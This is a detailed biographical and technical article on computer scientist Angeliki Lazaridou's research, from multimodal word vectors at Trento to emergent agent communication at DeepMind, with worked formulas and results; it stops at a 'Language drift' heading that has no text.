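# Angeliki Lazaridou: her career and research from Trento to Google DeepMind

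## Education and the move to DeepMind

Angeliki Lazaridou is a computer scientist who studies how machines learn and use language. In her best-known experiments, from 2016 onwards, two artificial agents could succeed only by working out a shared code. At Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, she later studied how language models handle events that happened after their training text was written, and worked on the Gemini models.

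### Athens and Saarbrücken

The main source for Lazaridou's early career is a curriculum vitae she posted on her website, apparently in early 2016. She received her first degree, in informatics and telecommunications, from the University of Athens in June 2010. Her thesis, written in Greek under George Paliouras and Panagiotis Stamatopoulos, was on sentiment classification, which automatically sorts texts by whether they express a favourable or unfavourable opinion. She classified the opinion expressed about each entity in a text, because a news item may praise one company and attack its rival, and a single label for the whole item would miss the difference. She published a method for this problem with Paliouras and two others in 2011. From August to November of that year, she worked at his institute, the research centre "Demokritos" in Athens, on a system that classified opinions in news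 blogs.

By then she was already a master's student on a joint European programme in language and communication technologies, funded from 2010 to 2012 by an Erasmus Mundus scholarship from the European Commission. Saarland University in Saarbrücken awarded her an M.A. in computational linguistics in December 2012. Ivan Titov and Caroline Sporleder supervised her thesis, *A Bayesian Model for Joint Induction of Sentiment, Aspect and Discourse Information*. It grew out of her work on product reviews as Titov's research assistant in the first half of 2011.

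In the title, an "aspect" is the feature being discussed, such as a phone's battery or price, and "discourse information" is how one stretch of text relates to the next. In "the screen is superb, but the battery dies by noon", the word "but" is a clue that the topic may have changed and that the opinion has probably turned. The Bayesian model treats sentiment, aspect and discourse relation as hidden variables and infers the values that best explain the text. Because it infers them together, evidence about one can improve the estimates of the others. The three published a version in 2013 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. Its title adds the word "unsupervised", which means that the model learned without human labels for sentiment, aspect or discourse relation.

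Her first recorded stay in Trento was in the summer of 2012, before she finished her Saarland degree. She spent three months as an intern at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in the city, where Claudio Giuliano supervised her work on entity linking, which connects a mention in a text to the right Wikipedia article. She built a system to test whether better linking improved machine translation. The University of Trento was also a partner in her master's programme. Its local coordinator, according to her university page, is Raffaella Bernardi, a linguist who belonged to the team behind Marco Baroni's largest grant of those years and later wrote several papers with Lazaridou. No source explains why Lazaridou chose Trento for her doctorate, but these connections make the choice unsurprising.

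### Baroni's group at Trento

Lazaridou wrote her doctorate under Baroni at the university's Center for Mind/Brain Sciences (CIMeC). Her CV has no starting date for it, but her first papers with him appeared in 2013. Baroni received his doctorate in linguistics from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2000 and became an associate professor at Trento in 2013, according to ICREA, the Catalan research institution he later joined. His group worked within CIMeC's Language, Interaction and Computation Laboratory (CLIC) and specialized in distributional semantics.

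Distributional semantics represents a word's meaning as a vector, a list of numbers, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Baroni (2015), in *Singing Hamsters and Talking Machines*, gave an example with an invented word: anyone who reads that "a cute little wampimuk was sleeping behind the tree" will gather that a wampimuk is some small, harmless mammal. A program can exploit the same evidence by counting. Suppose that in some collection of texts "musician" occurs 30 times near "song", 20 times near "stage" and once near "salad", that the counts for "singer" are 15, 10 and 0, and that those for "cucumber" are 0, 1 and 40. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

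cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For counts like these, it ranges from 0, when two words share no contexts, to 1, when their contexts occur in the same proportions. "Musician" and "singer" score above 0.99, although one is twice as frequent as the other. "Musician" and "cucumber" score about 0.04. Real systems use thousands of contexts and very large collections of text, such as all of Wikipedia.

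Counting was the older way to obtain such vectors. The newer way was to train a neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths change during training to reduce its errors. The network starts with arbitrary word vectors and adjusts them until each word's vector predicts that word's neighbours well. Given "the tired gentleman sat on the sofa", it changes the numbers for "gentleman" so that "tired" and "sofa" become slightly more probable nearby. *Don't count, predict!* (Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski, 2014) compared the two methods systematically and found that prediction worked better.

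A language model also learns by prediction, but it predicts how a text continues. After "the cat sat on the", it should give "mat" a high probability and "although" a low one. When Lazaridou was a student, such models were mostly components of speech recognition or translation systems.

The Trento group built on single-word vectors by developing a theory of how they combine. Its project COMPOSES (Compositional Operations in Semantic Space) was funded by a Starting Grant of €1,117,636 from the European Research Council, with Baroni as principal investigator, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. A word's meaning can depend on the words around it. As Baroni pointed out, a white wall, a white face and white wine are white in different ways, so a small set of general rules is not enough. The group's programs instead analysed many phrases in which "white" precedes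 a noun. From the way the contexts varied with the noun, they learned a rule for "white" that they could apply to a phrase missing from the training text, such as "white cat".

According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the system offered "false belief" as a paraphrase of "fallacy" and could tell that "peaceful attorney" makes more sense than "parallel biscuit", although it had not encountered either phrase before. The summary also gives the example of a "live fish transporter", which is more likely to be a transporter of live fish than a fish transporter who is alive. Lazaridou worked on this kind of ambiguity with Eva Maria Vecchi and Baroni in a 2013 paper whose title begins *Fish transporters and miracle homes*. It examines how vectors can help a program decide which words in such a phrase belong together. In a second paper that year, with Marco Marelli, Roberto Zamparelli and Baroni,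 she applied composition within words, deriving the meaning of a complex word from its parts.

The summary describes the aim of COMPOSES as "truly human-like meaning comprehension". Baroni was more cautious in his 2015 essay, where he wrote that the system handled only very local context. It could work out what "white" means when applied to faces, but to know which animal "the white cat" refers to, a program would have to follow the whole conversation and perhaps look around the room.

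The computational linguist Gemma Boleda called CLIC a world leader in distributional semantics in *Linking Objects to Vectors in distributional semantics* (2014), her proposal for a European fellowship there. Applicants have good reason to praise their hosts, but Baroni's work on combining word vectors with each other and with images did bring him wide recognition, and ICREA lists a test-of-time award from the ACL among his honours. Boleda's training plan also gives a rare outside view of Lazaridou as a student. Boleda, who described herself as an established researcher, expected to learn the laboratory's techniques partly from its doctoral students, and named three: Lazaridou, Germán Kruszewski and Nghia The Pham.

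In the same proposal, Boleda wrote that word vectors can show that a musician is in general similar to a singer, but not whether a particular person is one. The vectors connect words only with other words. Grounding, the missing step, ties words to something outside language, such as images, objects or actions. A child who hears "dog" while a dog runs past, for example, has a grounded use for the word.

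Baroni's (2015) slides for a talk in Grenoble, *Grounding word representations in the visual world*, show the mistakes a model can make when it is trained only on text. One such model gave the typical colour of clover as blue, coffee as green, crows as white and the sky as green. Writers seldom mention that the sky is blue, so text contains few mentions of the most obvious facts about the visible world. The slides also list nearest neighbours that are odd in a different way. The closest words to "bachelor" were "bachelor's", "master's" and "doctorate", and those to "gentleman" included Lestrade and Utterson, two characters from Victorian fiction. Such vectors describe the world only indirectly, through the texts they were built from.

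Lazaridou is the first collaborator listed on Baroni's title slide, and grounding became the subject of her doctorate, *From predictive to interactive multimodal language learning* (2016). Her CV from early 2016 lists fourteen published papers, ten of them with Baroni, and five more under submission. She was a student chair for the research workshop at that year's North American computational linguistics conference and was due to teach a tutorial on multimodal learning with Desmond Elliott and Douwe Kiela at the ACL meeting.

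### Princeton, Facebook and DeepMind

From June to September 2015, Lazaridou was a research intern in the medical imaging and computer vision laboratory of Siemens Healthcare in Princeton, New Jersey. She worked under Francisco Pereira on a system to decode brain activity into sequences of words. The system used recurrent neural networks, which suit text because they process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. None of the papers in her CV is about brain decoding, so how well the system worked is unknown.

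Lazaridou was a finalist for Facebook's PhD fellowship in January 2015. That September, at the end of her summer in America, she gave an invited talk at Facebook AI Research, the company's basic research laboratory. She also spoke that summer to IBM's Watson group and at the University of Pennsylvania. Baroni joined the Facebook laboratory in 2016.

Lazaridou also spent time at Facebook AI Research before she went to DeepMind. The first page of the paper that made her name, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni's *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), lists her under both Facebook AI Research and the University of Trento in its first version, dated 21 December 2016. It gives a Trento email address for her and does not mention DeepMind. Her CV from the beginning of 2016 lists no post at Facebook, so she must have started there during that year. The page does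 not make clear whether she was an intern or an employee. Bylines are also only rough evidence of where someone worked, since this one lists Baroni under Trento alone, though he joined Facebook that year.

The paper also marks a change of method. Its two agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward that follows. One agent sends a symbol, the other uses it to choose between two pictures, and both receive 1 point if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. They have no correct messages to imitate. Lazaridou presented the work in a contributed talk, *Multi-Agent Communication and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), at a workshop on dialogue at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In her thesis abstract, she describes interactive learning between two agents as "on-going work", so the end of her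 doctorate and her time at Facebook seem to have overlapped.

These documents do not give the exact date of Lazaridou's thesis defence or of her move to DeepMind. Trento's repository dates her 112-page thesis to 2016, and her CV lists December 2016 as the expected end of her doctorate. The Facebook byline suggests that she did not join DeepMind much before the end of that year. In DeepMind's 2020 overview of its language research, the first of her team's selected papers is one she co-wrote on negotiation between agents, from a spring 2018 conference. Authors submit to that conference the previous autumn, so 2017 is the most likely year for her move.

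Raquel Fernandez (2019), in *CLS Speaker Series*, announced a February seminar by Lazaridou at the University of Amsterdam and named Google DeepMind as her employer. The biography for Lazaridou's talk at Edinburgh on 21 May, *Multi-agent language games for language learning*, lists her as a senior research scientist at DeepMind. The date she received that title is not on record.

The abstracts of the two talks open with almost the same argument, and much of its wording comes from the 2016 paper. Lazaridou argued that distributional models and other systems that learn from existing text are excellent at picking up statistical associations between symbols but miss what people use words for, which is to coordinate with others and make things happen. She was criticizing the field she had trained in, having done her doctorate in one of the leading laboratories for distributional semantics. She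 continued to make the argument after moving from Facebook to DeepMind, where her colleagues on multi-agent communication and dialogue by 2020 were Kris Cao and Laura Rimell.

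## Doctoral research: learning word meaning from text and images

A program that knows words only through other words cannot check whether "there is a dog in the room" is true. Lazaridou, Bruni and Baroni (2014) used this example in *Is this a wampimuk?* to distinguish two shortcomings of text-based word vectors. The vectors lack the perceptual knowledge that people have about a concept, and they do not refer to objects in the world. The three researchers thought the lack of reference was possibly the more serious shortcoming, since people use language to communicate about things.

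In their 2016 ACL tutorial, *Multimodal Learning and Reasoning*, Elliott, Kiela and Lazaridou later named the two remedies representational grounding and referential grounding. The first combines text and pictures into one richer vector for each word. The second keeps word vectors and image vectors separate and learns a function that maps one to the other. Lazaridou worked on both as a doctoral student.

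### Cross-modal mapping

The function is a cross-modal mapping, trained to translate between pictures and words as if they were two languages. In the wampimuk experiments, a program found small distinctive patches in each picture, sorted them into several thousand recurring types and counted each type, much as a distributional model counts neighbouring words. It then compressed the counts to 300 numbers. The word vectors, also 300 numbers long, were built from 2.7 billion words of web text and Wikipedia.

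For some concepts the system had both kinds of vector, and it learned the mapping from these pairs. In the simplest version, the mapping is a matrix M that makes the squared differences between predicted and true word vectors as small as possible:

M = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀW

Each row of V is an image vector, and the same row of W is the vector of the word for what the image shows. To name a new image, the system multiplies its vector by M and finds the word vector that has the highest cosine with the result. Because word vectors come from ordinary text, the system can choose a word that had no image in training, which researchers call zero-shot learning.

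Suppose, for example, that an image vector counts just two things, furry patches and round metal patches, and a word vector counts how often the word occurs near "feed" and near "wheel". The system is trained on two pairs: a picture of a dog, (4, 0), with the word vector (8, 2), and a picture of a truck, (0, 5), with the word vector (0, 10). The matrix that fits both pairs turns each furry patch into (2, 0.5) and each metal patch into (0, 2). A new picture has three furry patches and one round metal one, so the matrix maps it to 3 × (2, 0.5) + 1 × (0, 2) = (6, 3.5). If the word vectors are (5, 2) for "hamster", (8, 2) for "dog" and (1, 9) for "bus", their cosines with (6, 3.5) are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.60. The system picks the highest, "hamster", although it has never had a labelled picture of one.

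Real pictures were much harder. In one test, the system trained on 71 concepts and then had to name tiny pictures of 19 others, choosing among all 90 words. The linear mapping ranked the right word first for 2.4% of pictures, against 1.1% by chance. A small neural network, which can also learn non-linear relations, did best of the four methods tried. It ranked the right word first for 3.9% of pictures and in the top ten for 38%. With cluttered pictures from the web and about 9,500 concepts, the network ranked the right word first in 0.8% of cases, but its errors often made sense. For "tiger", the nearest words were "cat", "microchip", "kitten", "vet" and "pet", and for "bakery" they included "quiche", "bread" and "pie".

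Zero-shot learning also assumes that the learner already knows the new word well from text, which is seldom true of a child. Psychologists call a child's ability to connect a word with a thing after a single encounter "fast mapping". To imitate it, Lazaridou and colleagues built the vectors for 34 familiar nouns from a few randomly chosen sentences each. Guessing would rank the right word about 17th on average. The system's average rank for the right word was 12.6 with one sentence per word, 8.1 with five, and 5.5 with the whole text collection. Some mistakes came from the pictures. For example, the system labelled a cooker "potato", apparently because photographs of cookers show the rest of the kitchen too.

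The mapping can also run from words to pictures. With Dat Tien Nguyen, Bernardi and Baroni, Lazaridou mapped vectors learned from text into the space of image vectors and generated pictures from the result. Baroni introduced the idea in his Grenoble slides by describing the hyrax, a small relative of the elephant that readers can roughly imagine without having seen one.

### Hubs

One fault in the nearest-neighbour search kept accuracy down. Certain vectors, known as hubs, turn up as neighbours of a great many items with which they have nothing to do. Hubs are common wherever vectors have many dimensions, but Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving Zero-Shot Learning by Mitigating the Hubness Problem*, found that mapping makes them much worse. They studied the problem mainly in translation, where a linear mapping takes an English word's vector into a space of 200,000 Italian ones.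 The hubness of an Italian word y is the number of test words x, from a set P, that have y among their k nearest neighbours:

Nₖ(y) = |{x ∈ P : y ∈ NNₖ(x)}|

They took 1,500 test words and listed the 20 nearest neighbours of each. When they searched with the true Italian vectors, no word appeared in more than 11 of the lists. With the mapped vectors, the worst hubs appeared in 40 or more. Many hubs were stray text from web pages, such as "blockmonthoff" and "04.02.05", and the system translated "backwardness" as "11/09/2002".

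Their remedy reverses the search. The usual method starts from the mapped vector for "backwardness" and finds the nearest Italian word. The corrected method starts from each Italian word, ranks all the mapped English words by their closeness to it, and chooses the Italian word on whose list "backwardness" ranks highest. A hub is close to so many English words that any one of them tends to rank low on its list. The correct translation, "arretratezza", is close to fewer English words, so "backwardness" ranks higher on its list. With 5,000 training pairs, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. The gains for pictures were smaller in absolute terms, from 1.0% to 1.5% for naming a picture and from 0.6% to 2.2% for finding a picture of a named thing.

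This correction left the mapping unchanged. Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni (2015), in *Hubness and Pollution*, traced the fault to least-squares training, the method behind the matrix M. When the evidence is unclear, a prediction near the average keeps squared errors low. The mapped vectors therefore cluster near the centre of the space, and the words that lie there become neighbours of them all. For each dimension, the list of true values (y) is the sum of a list of predictions (ŷ) and a list of errors (ε) at right angles to the predictions. By Pythagoras, ‖y‖² = ‖ŷ‖² + ‖ε‖², so the predictions cannot vary more than the true values. This proof covers only the training items and ordinary least squares, but predictions for the test items also varied less than the true values.

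Lazaridou and her colleagues replaced least squares with max-margin training, which imposes a penalty unless the mapped vector is closer to the right word than to a wrong one by a set margin. Hubs then made up 22% of the first guesses for pictures, down from 56%.

The system still had a second problem, which the team called pollution. When it chose among 5,100 words, it gave 88% of the test pictures a word from its training set, although none of those words could be correct. The team therefore made stand-in image vectors, called "visual chimeras", for words without pictures by averaging the image vectors of related words. The chimera for "dolphin" combined whales, orcas and porpoises, but the one for "highland" included whisky and bagpipes. Finally, the team took more care in selecting the wrong words used as counterexamples in training. If the mapping sends a cat towards "truck", "truck"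 is a more useful counterexample than "dog". The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses after each change.

| Training method | English to Italian | Naming pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 29.7 | 1.1 |
| Max-margin | 38.4 | 1.9 |
| Max-margin with chimeras | 31.1 | 3.7 |
| Max-margin with chosen counterexamples | 40.2 | 5.6 (also with chimeras) |

Chimeras made translation worse, probably because pollution was a minor problem there and the averaging added noise. The improved system still misnamed about 19 pictures in 20, but the best previous system, choosing from a similar number of words, had named only 0.5% correctly.

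### The multimodal skip-gram model

For representational grounding, earlier researchers had usually built text vectors and image vectors separately and then merged them, which works only for words that have pictures. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2015), in *Combining Language and Vision with a Multimodal Skip-gram Model*, trained on both sources at once. They started from skip-gram, a standard way of learning word vectors by prediction, and added a second term for pictures. Training makes this quantity as large as possible:

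(1/T) Σₜ [L_ling(wₜ) + L_vision(wₜ)]

T is the number of words in the training text, and wₜ is the word at position t. The linguistic term is ordinary skip-gram:

L_ling(wₜ) = Σ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), for j from −c to c, leaving out 0

It adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the words actually found within c places of wₜ, with c set at 5. The visual term is

L_vision(wₜ) = −Σ max(0, γ − cos(u, v) + cos(u, v′))

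Here u is the word's vector, which training can change, and v is a fixed vector averaged from 100 pictures of the thing the word names. The sum runs over randomly chosen picture vectors v′ of other things, and γ is a margin of 0.5. Suppose u has a cosine of 0.7 with v and 0.1 with one v′. Then 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 is below zero, so there is no penalty. If the cosine with v′ is 0.4 instead, the penalty is 0.2, and training moves u towards v and away from v′.

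The visual term is zero for words without pictures. Only 5,100 words had pictures, and they made up about 5% of the 800 million words of Wikipedia text. The vectors of the other words changed indirectly, because all the vectors predict their neighbours through shared weights. A second version of the model, version B, also learns a matrix that maps between word vectors and image vectors during training.

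To evaluate the vectors, Lazaridou and colleagues compared the model's similarity scores for pairs of words with people's ratings. A score of 1 in the table would mean the model ranked the pairs exactly as people did.

| What people rated | Text only | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relatedness (MEN) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of meaning (SimLex-999) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
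| Similarity of meaning (SemSim) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Similarity of appearance (VisSim) | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Pictures helped with meaning as well as appearance. From text alone, the nearest neighbours of "donut" were "fridge", "diner" and "candy", and with pictures they were "pizza", "sushi" and "sandwich". Adding pictures also replaced "squirrel" with other birds of prey among the neighbours of "owl".

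The team also looked for effects on abstract words. They showed people a word with two pictures, one nearest to the word's vector and one chosen at random, and asked which was more closely related to the word. People significantly preferred the model's picture for 53% of concrete words that had no pictures in training, and for 23% of abstract words such as "freedom" and "theory". The model had therefore learned some link between abstract words and the visible world, though for most of these words people showed no clear preference for its picture.

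### The three learners of the thesis

People don't usually learn a language from an encyclopedia, even one with pictures. In her thesis, Lazaridou presented three models of human word learning, each set in a more natural learning situation than the one before.

The first learner is purely predictive. It receives text and pictures, but nobody communicates with it. Lazaridou compared it with people on new words, apparently in the work she published with the Trento psychologist Marco Marelli and Baroni as *Multimodal word meaning induction from minimal exposure to natural text* (2017). They gave people very short passages containing an unknown word and tested their verbal and visual intuitions about its meaning. People learned efficiently from so little text, and a distributional model behaved much as they did on the same task. *Distributional Modeling on a Diet* (2017), which opens with the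 wampimuk sentence, adds that a single context word can be highly informative. That may be why one randomly chosen sentence had taught the 2014 system so little.

The second learner learns from what caregivers say to children during play rather than from text written for readers. Lazaridou developed it with Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University, Raquel Fernández of the University of Amsterdam and Baroni. Caregivers' speech is full of "peekaboo" and "hmm", and it rarely defines anything. When a mother asks "what's this" with a ring and a hat in view, the learner must also work out which object she means. Most earlier models received the scene as a list of labels, such as RING and HAT. *Multimodal Semantic Learning from Child-Directed Input* (Lazaridou, Chrupała and colleagues, 2016) used realistic images instead and added social cues that helped indicate which object the speaker meant.

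Baroni reported early results in July 2015, before the paper appeared. The task was to match 36 words with 17 objects, and the score, which has a maximum of 1, penalizes both wrong and missed matches. The multimodal skip-gram model scored 0.75. Three earlier models scored between 0.53 and 0.55, although a combination of two of them reached 0.83. Baroni also listed eight words that occurred only once in the model's input. The model matched "bunny", "kitty", "cows" and "lambie" correctly, but matched "duck" and "rattle" to a hand and "moocows" to a pig. The hand errors are understandable, since hands are often in view when people play with toys.

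This learner has richer evidence but still only observes. It cannot speak, and nothing happens if it misunderstands. In the third model, two agents learn by interacting with each other. This model led to the game with two pictures that Lazaridou published at the end of 2016.

### The LAMBADA test

During the same period, Lazaridou helped build a text-only test for a weakness of language models. The models of the time could continue a sentence plausibly while losing track of the story. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016), which she wrote with eight others from Trento and Amsterdam, collects passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In one, the narrator sits under a tree with toast, fruit and cold water, and the last sentence reads "It almost made up for the lack of". The missing word is "coffee", which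 doesn't appear earlier in the passage.

The passages came from unpublished novels, so that knowledge of famous books would not help. The team first discarded every passage in which any of four simple language models gave the missing word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Two people, one after the other, then had to guess the word exactly from the whole passage. Finally, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and the team discarded the passage if any of them guessed the word. About one passage in 25 passed the human stages, which left 10,022, at an average cost of $1.24 each.

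LAMBADA includes only passages whose final word people could guess, so there is no separate human score. The best of the 2016 models scored 0.1%, while picking a random capitalized word from the passage scored 7.3%, because nearly half the answers were names. On unfiltered passages from the same novels, the best model guessed 21.9% of the final words correctly, so the low scores on LAMBADA were not simply due to bad models. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that their first filter had biased the test against standard language models, but argued that people could still solve it.

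OpenAI later tested two large language models on LAMBADA. GPT-2 got 63% of the words right in 2019, and GPT-3 got 86% in 2020 when its prompt included a few completed examples. The test is now too easy to separate the strongest models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from text alone, so keeping track of a story did not require the visual grounding that Lazaridou had worked on. Both models also rely on attention, which gives a network direct access to every earlier word in a passage. Paperno and colleagues had mentioned that attention might improve the scores, but they guessed that success would need a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about its contents.

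## Agents that develop their own code

In a 2018 workshop talk, *Emergence of (linguistic communication) through multi-agent interactions*, Lazaridou argued that a model trained on text learns the structure of language but not its function. For example, a person calls out "mind the step" to prevent a fall, but a model that only continues text learns that "step" often follows "mind the".

In her Edinburgh talk of May 2019, Lazaridou presented her remedy as a research programme. Agents would learn from success and failure in language games with each other, so they would need fewer human-labelled examples of language. The agents earn a reward for succeeding at a shared task, which leads them to develop their own code. Researchers therefore call this field emergent communication.

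### The game with two pictures

Her 2016 paper with Baroni and Alexander Peysakhovich of Facebook used a referential game, in which a sender must get a receiver to pick a target from several candidates. The philosopher David Lewis described such signalling games in 1969 to explain how signals can gain meaning by convention.

Lazaridou and colleagues collected 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday things, such as cats, apples and cars. Each game used photographs of two different things. The agents received each photograph as a vector from a pretrained image-recognition network rather than as raw pixels. The sender saw both vectors, with the target always first, and chose one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got the symbol and the two vectors in random order, compared the symbol with each picture and chose a picture.

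The agents learned by a standard rule called REINFORCE. After each game, it adjusts both networks in the direction that increases

R × [log p(symbol | images, target) + log p(choice | images, symbol)]

R is 1 if the receiver chose correctly and 0 if not. The first probability is the one the sender gave to the symbol it sent, and the second is the one the receiver gave to the picture it chose. At the start, both choices are arbitrary. Suppose the sender sends symbol 7 for a dog and the receiver chooses the dog. R is 1, so both choices become more probable for similar pictures. If the receiver chooses the car instead, R is 0 and nothing changes. Over thousands of games, chance successes build up into a convention.

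After 50,000 rounds of training, the agents succeeded in 99% to 100% of test games. One type of sender, which compared the two pictures feature by feature, used up to 58 of its 100 symbols. A more generic type used only two symbols and did almost as well. The researchers had the impression that these two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things.

To measure what the symbols meant, the team grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They calculated "purity", the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. If one symbol covers a cow, a sheep and a gun, two of the three are mammals, so the purity is 67%. With 20 categories, the best sender reached 46%, 27 points above chance, so its symbols were related to the categories but were far from being names for them.

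The team then tried to encourage more general meanings by showing the two agents different photographs of the same things. The sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier, so a message about the details of one photograph would be useless. The agents still succeeded in 92% to 100% of games. Purity rose slightly in all four designs that the team tested both ways. But the purity expected by chance rose too, and the margin above chance grew in only one design.

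The last experiment tested whether people could understand the messages. The sender alternated between playing the game and learning the English names of 100 kinds of object, so that each symbol corresponded to a word. The agents then played with a new set of pictures, most of which did not clearly show any of those objects. People saw two pictures and the sender's word, and chose the picture that seemed more related to the word. They were right 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. All ten people who saw "dolphin" picked the intended picture, a stretch of sea.

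### Do the symbols name anything?

Baroni himself helped raise the most damaging objection. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated the game and examined how the agents represented the pictures internally. They measured how similar each pair of pictures was for the sender, for the receiver and in the original image vectors. The sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with those of the original vectors. Two avocados that had been close together were far apart for the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had become nearly identical.

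Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image vectors with random numbers. Agents that had trained on identical photographs still won 95% of games, and those that had trained on different photographs won 87%. The random inputs depicted no objects, so the agents could not have been using the symbols to name them. When the researchers swapped target and distractor, the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the random pairs. A symbol apparently meant something like "the one with more of this low-level feature".

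This undermines purity as evidence of word-like meaning. Things of the same kind tend to look alike, so a code based on low-level features will partly match the categories anyway. The objection applies less to the test with people, because that sender was separately trained in naming. Baroni, Kharitonov and Dessì later reported in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* that agents could develop an interpretable code in a more realistic setting, so the failure was not inevitable.

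### Structured messages

English speakers can describe a blue square without having seen one, because "blue" and "square" keep their meanings in new combinations. Linguists call this property compositionality. Kottur, Moura and colleagues found in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) that agents do not develop compositionality just because they need to communicate.

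In their game, one agent saw an object and the other asked questions to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The 64 objects combined four colours, four shapes and four styles. When each agent had 64 symbols, the pair solved every training game, but the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own arbitrary pair of symbols. For objects held back from training, the agents got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time.

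Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for questions and four for answers, and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The agents had to reuse symbols consistently. The answer "1" meant blue after a question about colour and triangle after a question about shape. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%, but only because these restrictions ruled out the easier solutions.

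Lazaridou next studied whether structure in the agents' code depends on what they perceive. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), she and her DeepMind colleagues Karl Moritz Hermann, Karl Tuyls and Stephen Clark let the sender use several symbols and showed it only the target.

In the symbolic version, each object was a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a tail. With messages of up to ten symbols and five objects to choose from, the agents succeeded 98.5% of the time on familiar objects and 81.6% on new ones. Nearly all the messages about new objects were new, so the receiver could not have memorized them. On objects with random combinations of attributes, such as a square, red, furry, metallic object, the success rate fell to 42.6%, compared with 20% by chance.

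The team also measured topographic similarity, the correlation between how much objects differ and how much their messages differ. It is high when similar objects get similar messages. The agents scored 0.26 out of a maximum of 1. About a third of the mammals, for instance, had messages that began with the same two symbols. However, untrained networks also gave somewhat similar messages to similar objects, so some of this structure came from the input and the design of the networks.

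In the pixel version, the agents saw computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes and had no pretrained network to help them. They still succeeded in 86% to 94% of games, but small changes to the game transformed the code:

| Game | Distinct messages | What they conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | 1,068 | Mainly position, with horizontal at the start and vertical at the end |
| 2 candidates | 13 | Nothing the researchers could easily interpret |
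| 2 candidates, target in a different place for each agent | 8 | Mainly colour |
| The same, with colours and shapes balanced | 5 | Colour only |

Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the codes overfit to the particular game, and recommended more complex games and tests across several of them.

### Negotiation

In a referential game, the two agents always want the same outcome. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied agents whose goals can differ. Kris Cao, a doctoral student at Cambridge, did the work as an intern at DeepMind. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each had its own hidden values for the items, and neither got anything unless they reached a deal in time.

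The agents could exchange explicit proposals, strings of arbitrary symbols, or both. Game theorists call the symbol strings "cheap talk" because they carry no penalty, do not bind the sender and may be false. Self-interested agents, which earned only the value of their own share, learned to bargain fairly through proposals but made no use of cheap talk. With symbols alone, they achieved 75% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 77% when they could not communicate.

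"Prosocial" agents, which each earned the sum of the two shares, reached 99% with cheap talk and 95% without communication. Although the game was symmetric, they settled into the roles of speaker and listener. A separate program could work out the second agent's hidden values from the messages with 81% accuracy, but did little better than chance for the first agent's. Cao and colleagues took the results as support for the theory that language requires cooperation. They also suspected that the design was partly responsible, because the agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not later punish a partner that had misled them.

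### Larger populations

In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) largely accepted the objections to the early experiments. They called it "wishful thinking" to hope that a code good enough for the task would have other desirable properties. For example, a sender could distinguish two pictures by their average brightness, which might take only two symbols. They argued that the agents' code was "too human" in this respect, since human languages also economize on effort.

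They suggested changing the conditions under which agents learn, by limiting memory, as in the experiment by Kottur and colleagues, and by passing a code from one generation of learners to the next. In other work, with Edward Choi and Nando de Freitas, Lazaridou had agents simulate how others would understand their messages. With Tom Eccles and others, she gave speakers an extra reward for being informative and listeners an extra reward for responding to messages.

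Lazaridou and Baroni worried that researchers nearly always tested agents with the partners they had trained with, so success might show only that two networks had adapted to each other. Larger communities of agents looked promising because, in experiments, bigger groups of people develop more systematic languages.

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper co-written by Lazaridou, tested this idea on large photographic datasets. It also made the game harder, with up to 1,024 candidates instead of the usual 20 or fewer. Training became unstable at first, and average accuracy fell to 76%. A penalty for sudden changes in the sender's behaviour brought it back to 98.3%. Harder training also produced better codes. In tests with 1,024 candidates, agents trained with 64 candidates scored 87%, and those trained with 1,024 scored 96%.

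Chaabouni and colleagues found little or no systematic benefit from larger populations. They also found that topographic similarity, the measure Lazaridou had used in 2018, did not predict how well agents handled new photographs. Populations helped more when weaker senders imitated the best one and receivers pooled their guesses.

Lazaridou co-wrote *Revisiting populations in multi-agent communication* (2023). According to a summary in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), the paper found that populations of agents can develop more compositional codes if training keeps pairs partly separate, so that agents cannot simply adapt to one another.

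Lazaridou, Abhinav Gupta and Marc Lanctot also applied populations of agents to natural language. Their 2021 method adds agents to the population step by step instead of fixing it at the start. According to the abstract on Google Research's *Abhinav Gupta* page, agents trained this way did better than earlier ones with both familiar partners and people.

### Language drift

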